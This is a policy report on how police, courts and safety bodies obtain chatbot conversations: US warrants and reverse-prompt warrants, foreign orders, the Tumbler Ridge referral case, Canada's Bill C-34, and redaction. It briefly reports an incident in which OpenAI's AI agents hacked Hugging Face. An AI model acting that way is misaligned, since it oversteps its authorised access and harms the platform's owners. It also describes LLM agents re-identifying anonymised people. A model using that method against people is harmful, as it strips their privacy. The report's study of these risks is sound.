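The Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose voluntarily, but it also lets investigators demand users' records. Suppose the payroll fraudster and Marlow Freight are both in the United States. Several employees have lost a month's pay, and a detective has learned that whoever set up the fake login page used an email address that may also be linked to a ChatGPT account. Section 2703 of the Act gives the detective four tools.

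| Tool | Who approves it | Proof needed | What the provider hands over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preservation request | The agency itself | None | Nothing yet; it keeps a copy |
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or agency | Relevance to an investigation | Name, address, session times, IP addresses, payment details |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts suggesting the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Fuller account records |
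| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Prompts, outputs and uploads |

### From the detective's letter to the company's reply

The detective has to move quickly, because the fraudster deleted the conversation the next morning and OpenAI would normally erase it within 30 days. If OpenAI receives a valid preservation request, it keeps the data for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks (OpenAI, 2026). Christakis points out that these requests override both user deletion and the automatic deletion of temporary chats. They can't recover a conversation the company has already erased.

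With a subpoena, the government could learn that someone used the account from 14:07 to 14:19 on 3 November, shortly before the payroll email went out, but not what they typed. With a court order, it could also get more detailed records of when and how the person used the service. It's less clear whether either would cover the fraud score of 0.91. The score reveals something about what the user wrote, so a careful provider would treat it as content and wait for a warrant.

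To get a warrant, the detective must persuade a judge that there is a fair probability that the account contains evidence of a crime. The matching email address and session times would help. The warrant must also describe what the police may search for.

Section 2703 still appears to let investigators obtain some stored content with less than a warrant if they notify the user, though the *Warshak* decision on email undermined that option. OpenAI requires a warrant for content except in emergencies. xAI's policy is more ambiguous, according to Pfefferkorn, because it refers to "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without separating content from account data.

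OpenAI asks that a demand name the account, the kinds of records and the period, and it provides only what the demand specifies. It tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as danger to someone. Notice gives the user a chance to challenge the demand in court, but it could also lead a fraudster to destroy other evidence, so investigators often ask a judge to delay it.

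Anthropic encourages agencies to get data directly from the customer where possible. If the fraudster had used a chatbot account that Marlow Freight paid for, the police might not need to approach the provider.

### How many demands the companies receive

OpenAI's latest counts, published on its *Trust & transparency* page, cover January to June 2026. They include the number of requests received but not the number that led to disclosure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports for July to December 2025 give both figures. Anthropic's was the newest report listed on its transparency page when the company updated the page in July 2026.

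| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for account data | Emergency requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75, of which 62 led to disclosure | 224, of which 146 led to disclosure | 10, of which 1 led to disclosure |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2, both of which led to disclosure | 20, of which 7 led to disclosure | 0 |

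OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, according to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). It received 794 in the first half of 2026, about 11 times as many. Pfefferkorn had predicted a rise, reasoning that other agencies follow once they learn that a company can supply useful data.

Disclosures are still very rare for services of this size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that October.

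The table leaves out national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for 2024. The table also leaves out conversations that police find on a suspect's own phone. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave officers his passcode, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

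### A warrant for a known suspect

In one federal case, the FBI used a warrant to obtain a man's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The FBI alleged in an affidavit, reported by Court Watch, that he secretly filmed a woman he knew, used Grok to create more than 200 sexual videos of her without her consent, and harassed her husband, including by sending anonymous complaints to his employer.

Investigators already knew whose account they wanted. If the allegations are true, the prompts record part of the offence, and they would be far harder to explain away than a suspicious question.

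Conversations used to show a suspect's state of mind can be much less convincing. In the trial over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, a federal agent testified that he had reviewed more than 8,000 of the defendant's interactions with ChatGPT, according to California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*. Investigators had obtained more than 40 warrants for the defendant's home, vehicle and digital records. One juror later said she didn't believe the logs proved anything, and that she talked to ChatGPT all the time herself. TechSpot reported that the court had scheduled a retrial for October 2026.

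### Asking who typed a prompt

Investigators use a reverse-prompt warrant to find out from a company who typed a particular prompt. With an ordinary warrant, they already have a suspect and seek that person's records.

The first known federal example dates from September 2025. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several child sexual abuse sites on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had asked it what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. He also shared ChatGPT's reply with the agent.

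The user's ChatGPT prompt was unrelated to the crime, but few other people were likely to have entered it. The warrant described the user by the prompt, its approximate date and the text of ChatGPT's answers. It demanded names, IP addresses, session histories and other identifying information for April 2025. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The authorities later arrested a suspect.

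Pfefferkorn considered this warrant properly limited because the combination of prompt and answers was very unlikely to match anyone else. Other warrants could be much broader. If the police asked who had requested an email from Marlow Freight's payroll office on 3 November, they might get one account. If they asked for everyone who had requested a payroll email that month, they would also get genuine security trainers and payroll staff.

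Two older kinds of reverse warrant show how such demands can spread.

| Type of warrant | What it asks for | Innocent people it could include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geofence | Phones near a place at a particular time | People at a church beside the crime scene |
| Keyword | People who searched for a word or phrase | A taxi driver who looked up the address of a later arson |
| Reverse-prompt | People who sent a prompt or received an answer | A security trainer who asked for the same scam email |

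Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. These warrants relied on location history, which Google now stores only on users' devices, so it can no longer answer them. Google has also resisted some keyword warrants. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 demand for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad", although it had complied with earlier warrants in the same investigation.

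A prompt usually contains more detail than a search query or a map location, so a reverse-prompt warrant can be very precise. But a provider with good classifiers could search by meaning as well. A demand to identify everyone who had asked, in any words, how to avoid immigration officers would expose many people who had done nothing illegal. OpenAI requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which gives it grounds to resist such a demand. It is unknown how OpenAI would apply this rule to a warrant that matched several accounts.

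### What *Chatrie* decided

*Chatrie v. United States* began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia in 2019. The police obtained a geofence warrant covering a 150-metre radius over one hour. Google first gave them location data without names for 19 users. Officers chose nine for closer study, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a Fourth Amendment search. The government had argued that two hours of location data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments and wrote that people don't lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

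The Court left it to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had heard the case, to decide whether this warrant was valid. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had ruled in 2024 that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant, one that lets officials search without proper limits.

The decision helps users who want courts to protect their prompts, because typing a question into a chatbot is also something people ordinarily do on their phones. But the ruling is about location data, and according to Best Lawyers, only its reasoning applies beyond that, not its holding.

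Even if courts protect prompts, they will still have to decide what makes a reverse-prompt warrant valid. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the police had chosen which users to examine more closely without going back to the magistrate. A reverse-prompt warrant that began with 19 unnamed accounts would have the same weakness unless a judge set the criteria for narrowing the list or approved each step.

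Justice Neil Gorsuch went further on another point, arguing that the government searched Chatrie's data as soon as it compelled Google to look through it. If courts adopted that view, a reverse-prompt warrant could count as a search of many users' chats even if it produced only one name.

Defendants may gain little from this at first. Courts can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on it in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that this exception would almost certainly defeat Chatrie's claim. Police using one of the first reverse-prompt warrants could make the same argument, because no binding federal decision had addressed such warrants by May 2026.

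### Demands from Britain, the EU and Canada

British police seeking a British user's conversation with an OpenAI model would need evidence held by a US company, because OpenAI serves British users through its US company and those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through its Irish one. The traditional way to get such evidence is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain it under the second country's law. This can take months.

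The US-UK Data Access Agreement, which came into force in October 2022, offers a quicker route. A British judge can make an overseas production order, which goes directly to the American provider, and the agreement lifts the US ban on disclosing the content it asks for. The order must concern serious crime and specify a person, account or other identifier. It can't target Americans or people in the United States. These limits would allow the Leeds detective to obtain a British payroll fraudster's conversations, but they rule out collecting 100,000 flagged conversations for research.

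The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provides separate powers for British intelligence agencies and some other authorities. An interception warrant can cover stored messages as well as live ones. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve it. The permitted grounds include national security and serious crime. The Act also lets a wider group of public bodies seek authorisation to obtain communications data, which is roughly what this report calls account data. The Act's broad definition of a telecommunications operator probably includes chatbot providers.

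Some powers in the 2016 Act do not require a named suspect. Intelligence agencies can obtain bulk warrants and keep large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. In principle, these powers come closest to giving a general view of how people misuse chatbots. AISI has none of them, and an American provider would still have to consider US law before complying.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets a judge in one member state send an order directly to a provider's office or representative in another. For example, a French judge investigating a payroll fraud could send an order to OpenAI's Irish company. The regulation set 18 August 2026 as its starting date. Providers normally have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. An order for content generally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, while an order to identify a subscriber can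 cover any crime.

The company might dispute whether the regulation applies to ChatGPT. The regulation covers services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is a defining part of the service. Saved chat history supports the argument that ChatGPT meets this condition, but temporary chats, which the company keeps only briefly, fit it less well.

Canada's lawful access bill, C-22, as introduced in 2026, would let police seek an order for a subscriber's identity on "reasonable grounds to suspect" a crime, a lower standard than the "reasonable grounds to believe" normally needed for content. It would also let the government require some providers to maintain the technical ability to answer lawful demands. Neither change would give the Canadian institute a right to study conversations. A Canadian statute also could not lift the US ban on disclosing content held by an American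 company. That would take an agreement with the United States like Britain's.

### Pressure on the company itself

Governments can also demand information about a provider's conduct instead of a user's. California's attorney general has sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity risks, including an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. If OpenAI was running those agents itself, their logs would be much easier to hand over because they would contain no customer messages.

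A more general reporting channel opened in the summer. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its advanced models. It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look proactively for security risks and "report any malicious activity" to the government, according to a letter from the commerce secretary reported by DW. US CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it might see some of these reports.

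Such reports could give officials a broader picture of misuse than any warrant could. But Anthropic's promise doesn't create an exception to the Stored Communications Act, so the company would still need a legal basis to include users' messages. A defendant could also argue that Anthropic had searched his chats for the government, because the government had made detection a condition of lifting the restrictions.

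### What a safety body could receive from investigators

Warrants and similar orders are powers of police, courts and intelligence agencies, mostly used for particular investigations. A safety body can't ask a judge for 1,000 random conversations to measure a classifier's error rate. It could lawfully learn from investigations in other ways.

Court records are the simplest source. Anyone can read evidence presented in open court or an unsealed affidavit, which is how the public learned about the Sherlock Holmes prompt. Police could also describe a method to AISI without identifying anyone, for example how the Marlow Freight fraudster used a story about staff training to get round a refusal.

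Actual transcripts are harder to share. In Britain, section 36 of the Data Protection Act allows police to reuse personal data for a purpose outside law enforcement only if the law authorises it. AISI would also need its own lawful basis to use the data. Its case would be stronger if the study directly helped prevent crime and the police sent only the relevant passages.

The 2016 Act sets tighter limits on material from an interception warrant. It restricts copying and disclosure to the minimum necessary for the authorised purposes, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. AISI staff with security clearance might receive some of this material for work on national security or serious crime, but general curiosity about how people use chatbots would not justify sharing it.

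US law differs because the Stored Communications Act mainly restricts providers, not an agency that already holds the records. The FBI might be able to share a transcript with US CAISI, subject to the terms of the warrant, any sealing order and the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies share records about individuals. If a grand jury had obtained the material, grand jury secrecy rules could also prevent disclosure.

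Unlike a provider's logs, police files can connect a conversation to what happened afterwards. OpenAI could not confirm the losses mentioned in the Cambodian scammers' chats, but a detective can check the victims' bank records. AISI could ask police forces to complete a short, anonymous form at the end of each fraud case, recording which AI tool the offender used, at what stage and how much the victims lost. The forms would show how AI contributed to crimes that police had investigated, but they would not cover unreported frauds.

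## When companies report users to the police

A provider that finds an alarming conversation can report it to the police without waiting for a warrant, and the decision is largely its own. In June 2025 OpenAI decided not to report a user, who carried out a mass shooting eight months later.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated system flagged the user's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the messages included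 references to gun violence.

On 10 February 2026 the user shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them children, and then killed herself. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and it shared that account with the police. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who came back had missed her.

Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. They now allow for the possibility that a user who never mentions a target, a weapon or a time is about to commit violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

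According to the letter, OpenAI had started working on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, the company could have reviewed the accounts it had already banned. O'Leary did not say whether it had. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to review old cases under the new criteria, and said that Altman had agreed. OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit. A review would also depend on how much of the old conversations OpenAI still had.

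Victims and their families have sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia announced its own suit there on 21 September. According to Weichel (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. It also alleges that one phone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, mental health care and firearms regulation.

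The allegation about the review team affects what OpenAI needs to fix, as well as who is to blame. If the reviewers saw no credible plan, the criteria may have been too narrow, and OpenAI's changes address that. If the reviewers wanted to call the police and managers overruled them, looser criteria would not be enough, and OpenAI would also need a rule about who makes the final decision.

### What the Canadian authorities received

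Federal ministers received explanations and promises from OpenAI, but BetaKit reported in March that the company had not shared the contents of the conversation with the government. Solomon said OpenAI would instead write a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders, which he would ask the Canadian institute to examine.

On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on its own report (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). "We will get accountability," he said. It is unclear whether the institute has finished or published that report.

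Protocols are company procedures, the least revealing of the five levels of access. If they are complete, the institute could learn from them what reviewers look for and who can overrule a recommendation. It could also invent conversations and ask OpenAI's staff to show how they would handle them, and neither step would expose a real user.

But a procedure shows only what is supposed to happen. An inspector who read OpenAI's 2025 procedure for catching banned users might have found nothing wrong with it, yet it missed the second account. The institute would have to read what the reviewers read, along with any record of their discussion, to judge the decision of June 2025. It would also need a sample of conversations that reviewers considered referring to the police but didn't, so that it could judge the new criteria. A few hundred with the names removed might be enough, but the legal limits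 on sharing transcripts would still apply because these are real people's messages.

British Columbia asked OpenAI for the conversation itself. Attorney General Niki Sharma said in September that the company had refused, and added, "We should all be asking them why". One possible reason is the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing messages. The emergency exception would no longer have applied, because the attack was over.

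The province may have more success through its lawsuit, because a court can order one side to hand over evidence to the other. Christakis describes a copyright case in which a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to give opposing lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. British Columbia wants the records of only one person, who is central to its claim. Even if the province obtains them, the judge could keep them confidential, so the Canadian institute might never see them.

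O'Leary promised the ministers a direct point of contact with Canadian police, but the Stored Communications Act could complicate future referrals. The Act's emergency exception, as worded, allows disclosure only to US government bodies, so OpenAI might have to send a user's messages to Canadian police through the FBI.

### What Bill C-34 would require

On 10 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would create a Digital Safety Act and a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to enforce that Act. The bill covers AI chatbots, though most of the public debate has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

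The bill applies to chatbots that can simulate a lasting, human-like relationship with a user. Geist (2026) points out in *Everything All At Once* that this definition depends on what a system can do rather than its purpose, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all qualify. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticizes much of the bill but considers the chatbot duties themselves reasonable.

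Under section 51, a chatbot must break off the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. It must then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is immediately available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a direct response to the shooting.

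The bill does not require companies to notify the police, but each company must publish a digital safety plan that sets out its criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding whether to do so. The plan must also state how many notifications the company made and in what circumstances. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* reproduces the parallel clause for other online services, which also requires the name of each police force and forbids including personal information. A later review, which Geist says would come after five years, would recommend whether to add a duty to notify.

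The words "if any" mean a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria, which would still be useful to know. The Canadian institute could compare companies' thresholds without negotiating with each one, and could ask, for example, why one company made 40 referrals when a rival of the same size made none.

Two other parts of the bill might give outsiders access to more than statistics. The Commission could accredit organisations whose main purpose is research or education, and give them access to companies' inventories of electronic data. Under the clause that Freezenet reproduces, the inventory must list the data behind the figures on police notifications. DLA Piper says accredited researchers could also get access to the data itself, subject to conditions on confidentiality and personal information. A university could apply, but it is less clear that the Canadian institute could,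 because it is part of a government department.

The Commission's inspectors would have the stronger power to demand any information they need to check compliance. An inspector who suspected that a chatbot was not complying with section 51 would have good reason to ask for the conversations in which it should have stopped. Hannaford (2026) objects that this power requires no warrant. The US ban on disclosing messages could hinder such requests.

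### Search and privacy under the Canadian Charter

Hannaford wrote his critique for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group that wants Parliament to reject the bill. He argues that a company can't find every dangerous conversation without scanning every conversation, and that people who know this will avoid sensitive subjects. He also warns that referrals could give police private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's approval to obtain.

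He relies on several decisions of Canada's Supreme Court. In *R. v. Duarte* (1990), the court held that the government can't use intermediaries to get around the limits on its own surveillance. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), it held that police need a warrant for an internet subscriber's identity even if the provider is willing to give it. In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), it held that people can still reasonably expect privacy in a text message after it has reached someone else's phone.

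The point about scanning is right for section 51, because a chatbot can't interrupt a threat it hasn't detected. But large providers already scan for violence, and software could interrupt the threat without any employee reading the chat. Hannaford also describes section 51 as requiring companies to refer conversations to crisis services, but the wording Geist quotes requires them to direct the user there, which doesn't involve sending anyone a transcript.

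His argument about police access is stronger against a duty to report than against the current C-34, which lets companies decide whether to report users. In *Spencer*, the police asked for the information, whereas a company makes a referral on its own initiative. If Parliament later required companies to report, they would be much more like the intermediaries in *Duarte*.

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a Charter statement tabled on 19 October, gives the government's own view of the bill, though the department notes that such a statement is not a legal opinion on whether a bill is constitutional. The statement lists protection from unreasonable search, under section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, among the main rights that the bill engages. A law that authorises a search must strike an appropriate balance between privacy and the state's interest, and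 intrude no more than reasonably necessary. On that test, an automatic interruption is easier to justify than a report to the police, because the state learns nothing about the user from an interruption.

MPs debated the bill in October and then sent it to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) predicts that the main arguments will be about the age ban and the definition of hate speech, so the rules on police notification may well pass unchanged.

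Setting up the regulator would probably take 18 months after the bill becomes law, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Even if Parliament passed the bill early in 2027, the first figures on referrals might not appear before late 2028.

### Two models for a duty to report

If Canada or another country decided to make companies report dangerous users, it could model the requirement on laws about child sexual abuse material or banking. De Mello Barreto compares the American versions of both.

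American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, but they don't have to look for it. Canada also has a reporting law for internet providers. Mandatory reporting works fairly well for images, because a reviewer can usually tell what an image shows and software can recognise known copies. Threats are harder to identify, because the same paragraph about a school shooting could come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or someone planning an attack. A company required to report threats might have to report all three to be sure of complying.

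The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 goes further by requiring American banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above set amounts. Congress passed it to help detect money laundering. Banks challenged the Act almost immediately, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three reasons: the government still needed legal process to obtain the records, the rules covered particular kinds of transaction rather than customers' affairs in general, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

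A similar law for chatbots might require providers to keep, for a fixed period, conversations flagged for a few serious dangers, such as biological weapons. Police would need a warrant to read them. This would have helped after the Tumbler Ridge attack, when nobody outside OpenAI could be sure what the company had kept. It would not have helped prevent the attack unless the law also required the company to report flagged conversations to the police.

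Writing the reporting rule would be difficult, because conversations have no equivalent of the cash amount that a bank clerk can check against a limit. A law that required a report whenever a classifier gave a score above 0.9 would be less precise than it looked, because the score depends on how each company built its classifier. For rare crimes, most of the reports would be false alarms. De Mello Barreto also notes that conversations can reveal intimate thoughts in a way that bank records don't, so American courts might demand stronger safeguards than they did in 1974.

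| Law | Must the company look? | Must it tell the authorities? | Main weakness for chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | No | Yes, about what it finds | A company can avoid reports by not looking |
| Bank Secrecy Act | It must record identities and transactions | Yes, above set amounts | No obvious equivalent of a set amount |
| Bill C-34 | In effect, to know when to interrupt | No, but it must publish its criteria and figures | A company may have no criteria |

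The weakness in the first row is the best-known objection to this kind of law. A company that has to report only what it finds can comply most easily by finding less. A provider that had run OpenAI's classifier in June 2025 would have had to file a report, while one with no classifier would have had nothing to report and would have broken no rule. De Mello Barreto compares this with Meta, which reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but can't detect them in encrypted WhatsApp messages.

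Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring companies to search as well. In the United States, that would weaken the argument that a company searches for its own reasons, which keeps its scanning outside the Fourth Amendment. C-34 avoids part of the problem by separating the duty to detect from the duty to report. A company has to detect threats in order to interrupt them, but detecting more doesn't oblige it to report more users to the police. Companies could still report fewer people if they feared bad headlines from the published figures, so the Commission would need to test detection separately, for example with invented conversations.

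OpenAI's criteria and C-34 both concern violence, so the provider would probably close the payroll fraudster's account without telling the police. A bank might be a better source for the police, because it would have records of where the stolen wages went.

### Where to set the threshold

Christakis uses Tumbler Ridge and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg to show what is at stake when companies decide whether to report a conversation to the police. A threshold that is too high can leave police unaware of a killer, while one that is too low can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction or venting anger, and that visit can itself end badly.

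In a hypothetical case, a provider bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. With strict criteria, the provider refers 20 users to the police, including four of the ten. With looser criteria, it refers 300, including nine of the ten. The looser criteria let it alert the police to five more attackers, but it also reports 275 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

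Christakis found that companies disclose almost nothing to the public about their criteria for referring users to the police, the number of referrals, or the error rates. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government requests, but these cover only cases in which the authorities approached the company. In her letter, O'Leary said OpenAI's work with Canada would cover transparency about its reports to the police, but she gave no number.

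The requirement that violence be imminent works badly for people whose intentions develop over months, though it suits cases where someone plans to act right away. The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June 2025 that nothing was about to happen. C-34 has broader wording, which refers to reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will cause death or serious injury and doesn't mention time. However, companies would only have to publish how they handle such cases.

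US law pulls the other way, because the less immediate the danger, the harder it is for OpenAI to rely on the emergency exception.

One argument for a lower reporting threshold is that the company sees only the chat. Local police may know that the user owns guns or that officers have been called to the house before, so a message that looks ambiguous to the company might alarm them. But a lower threshold could also leave police with files on hundreds of people who had done nothing worse than have an ugly conversation with a chatbot.

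Geist told BetaKit that he opposed lower, mandatory standards for reporting and compared them to having Google monitor people's emails and report on them. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots are different because companies design them to be agreeable and persuasive. She has a point, but it is mainly a reason to change how chatbots behave, as section 51 would, and doesn't show that the police should receive more conversations.

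Companies probably need different thresholds for different responses. An interruption and a helpline number barely inconvenience a harmless user, so a company can offer them on weak evidence. A request for a welfare check needs stronger evidence, and an emergency call that could send armed officers needs a specific and credible threat. The June 2025 account might have justified a welfare check even if it didn't justify an emergency call. Whether a visit would have changed anything depends on what the officers would have found and what powers they had.

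## Sharing transcripts with identities removed or in a secure environment

A provider can let a safety body study what people typed without revealing who they are. It can remove the names and send the text, or keep the text on its own systems and let researchers, or a program they have written, analyze it there.

### What redaction removes

Suppose one of AISI's 100,000 flagged conversations comes from a victim of the payroll fraud. Tom Ashby, an invented clerk at Marlow Freight, has received the scam email and asks a chatbot whether it is genuine. Redaction software looks for names, phone numbers and other types of identifier on its list, and replaces each with a label.

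| Version | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Original | "Tom Ashby here, payroll at Marlow Freight. Is this email from Janet Crowe real?? Ring me on 07700 900142. Im the only one on nights and since i started dialysis in june I carnt just stay on and ask her. We're the yard under the white cliffs" |
| Redacted | "NAME here, payroll at COMPANY. Is this email from NAME real?? Ring me on PHONE. Im the only one on nights and since i started dialysis in june I carnt just stay on and ask her. We're the yard under the white cliffs" |

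The message still shows that the writer works nights in payroll, has been on dialysis since June and is probably in Dover, so any colleague would recognise him. The misspelling "carnt" could also help someone match the message to posts under his own name.

Deleting those details too would make the message less useful to a researcher studying payroll fraud, who would want to know that Tom works alone at night and so has nobody to ask about a strange email.

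OpenAI's redaction has similar limits. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that its process removes names, contact information and numeric identifiers but is not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or a user's immigration status. A reader could therefore learn about a user's illness without knowing who the user is.

### The New York Times case

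The largest known transfer of redacted chatbot conversations comes from the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI. The publishers sought ChatGPT logs to show how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. According to OpenAI's filing, they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually agreed to 20 million.

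The two sides still disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample. In an *Order* of 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang directed it to do so. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the court's protective order and the company's own "exhaustive de-identification" did not adequately protect users. She also pointed to a California case where the court had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily.

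In December, Wang refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

Ten days later, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). A month earlier, OpenAI had argued that its process left too much private information in the text. Both complaints could be right. News articles are full of names, so software that masks names would damage the passages the newspapers were looking for but leave a user's description of an illness intact.

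On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes the order, which told the parties to agree on a way to de-identify the logs in light of her rulings on the first sample. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) gives the same total of 88 million and reports that these conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Including the first sample, the orders cover 108 million conversations if none of the sets overlap.

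According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the first sample comes from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024 and excludes business and API customers. Only the newspapers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants were to have access, but Wang later gave the same right to the authors suing OpenAI in related cases. The protective order forbids them to make the data public. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* also mentions access controls meant to stop the Times copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant.

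Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* thought there was almost no risk of anyone re-identifying users in this case. That seems fair, because the readers are few, a judge supervises them, and they are looking for copied articles, so they have little reason to find out who Tom Ashby is. AISI could accept similar restrictions on its staff, but it studies crime alongside national security partners, so it would more often come across conversations by people whom someone in government wanted to find.

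The case also shows roughly how much work this takes. OpenAI keeps old conversations compressed in offline storage and has to unpack them before it can search or redact them. According to the newspapers, it had spent two and a half months on the 20 million conversations by the end of October 2025. AISI's 100,000 would take far less work.

### Experiments in re-identification

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters worked out who one of them was. That work took skilled people, but three studies published in 2026 showed that language models with web search can now do much of it cheaply.

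In two of the studies, researchers tried to identify scientists in a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025 after redacting some details. An AI interviewer had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists appeared to discuss published work, and linked six of them to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

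In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had succeeded with nine, though they could not fully verify the matches. They then ran a larger test with known answers, using 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and asked an AI agent to identify each person. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to process.

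These people had not tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. The agent also worked from a summary of each person's posts, which can reveal much more than a single conversation. AISI's request could expose similar detail, because the random code for each account would let a reader combine a job mentioned in one chat with a town from another and an illness from a third.

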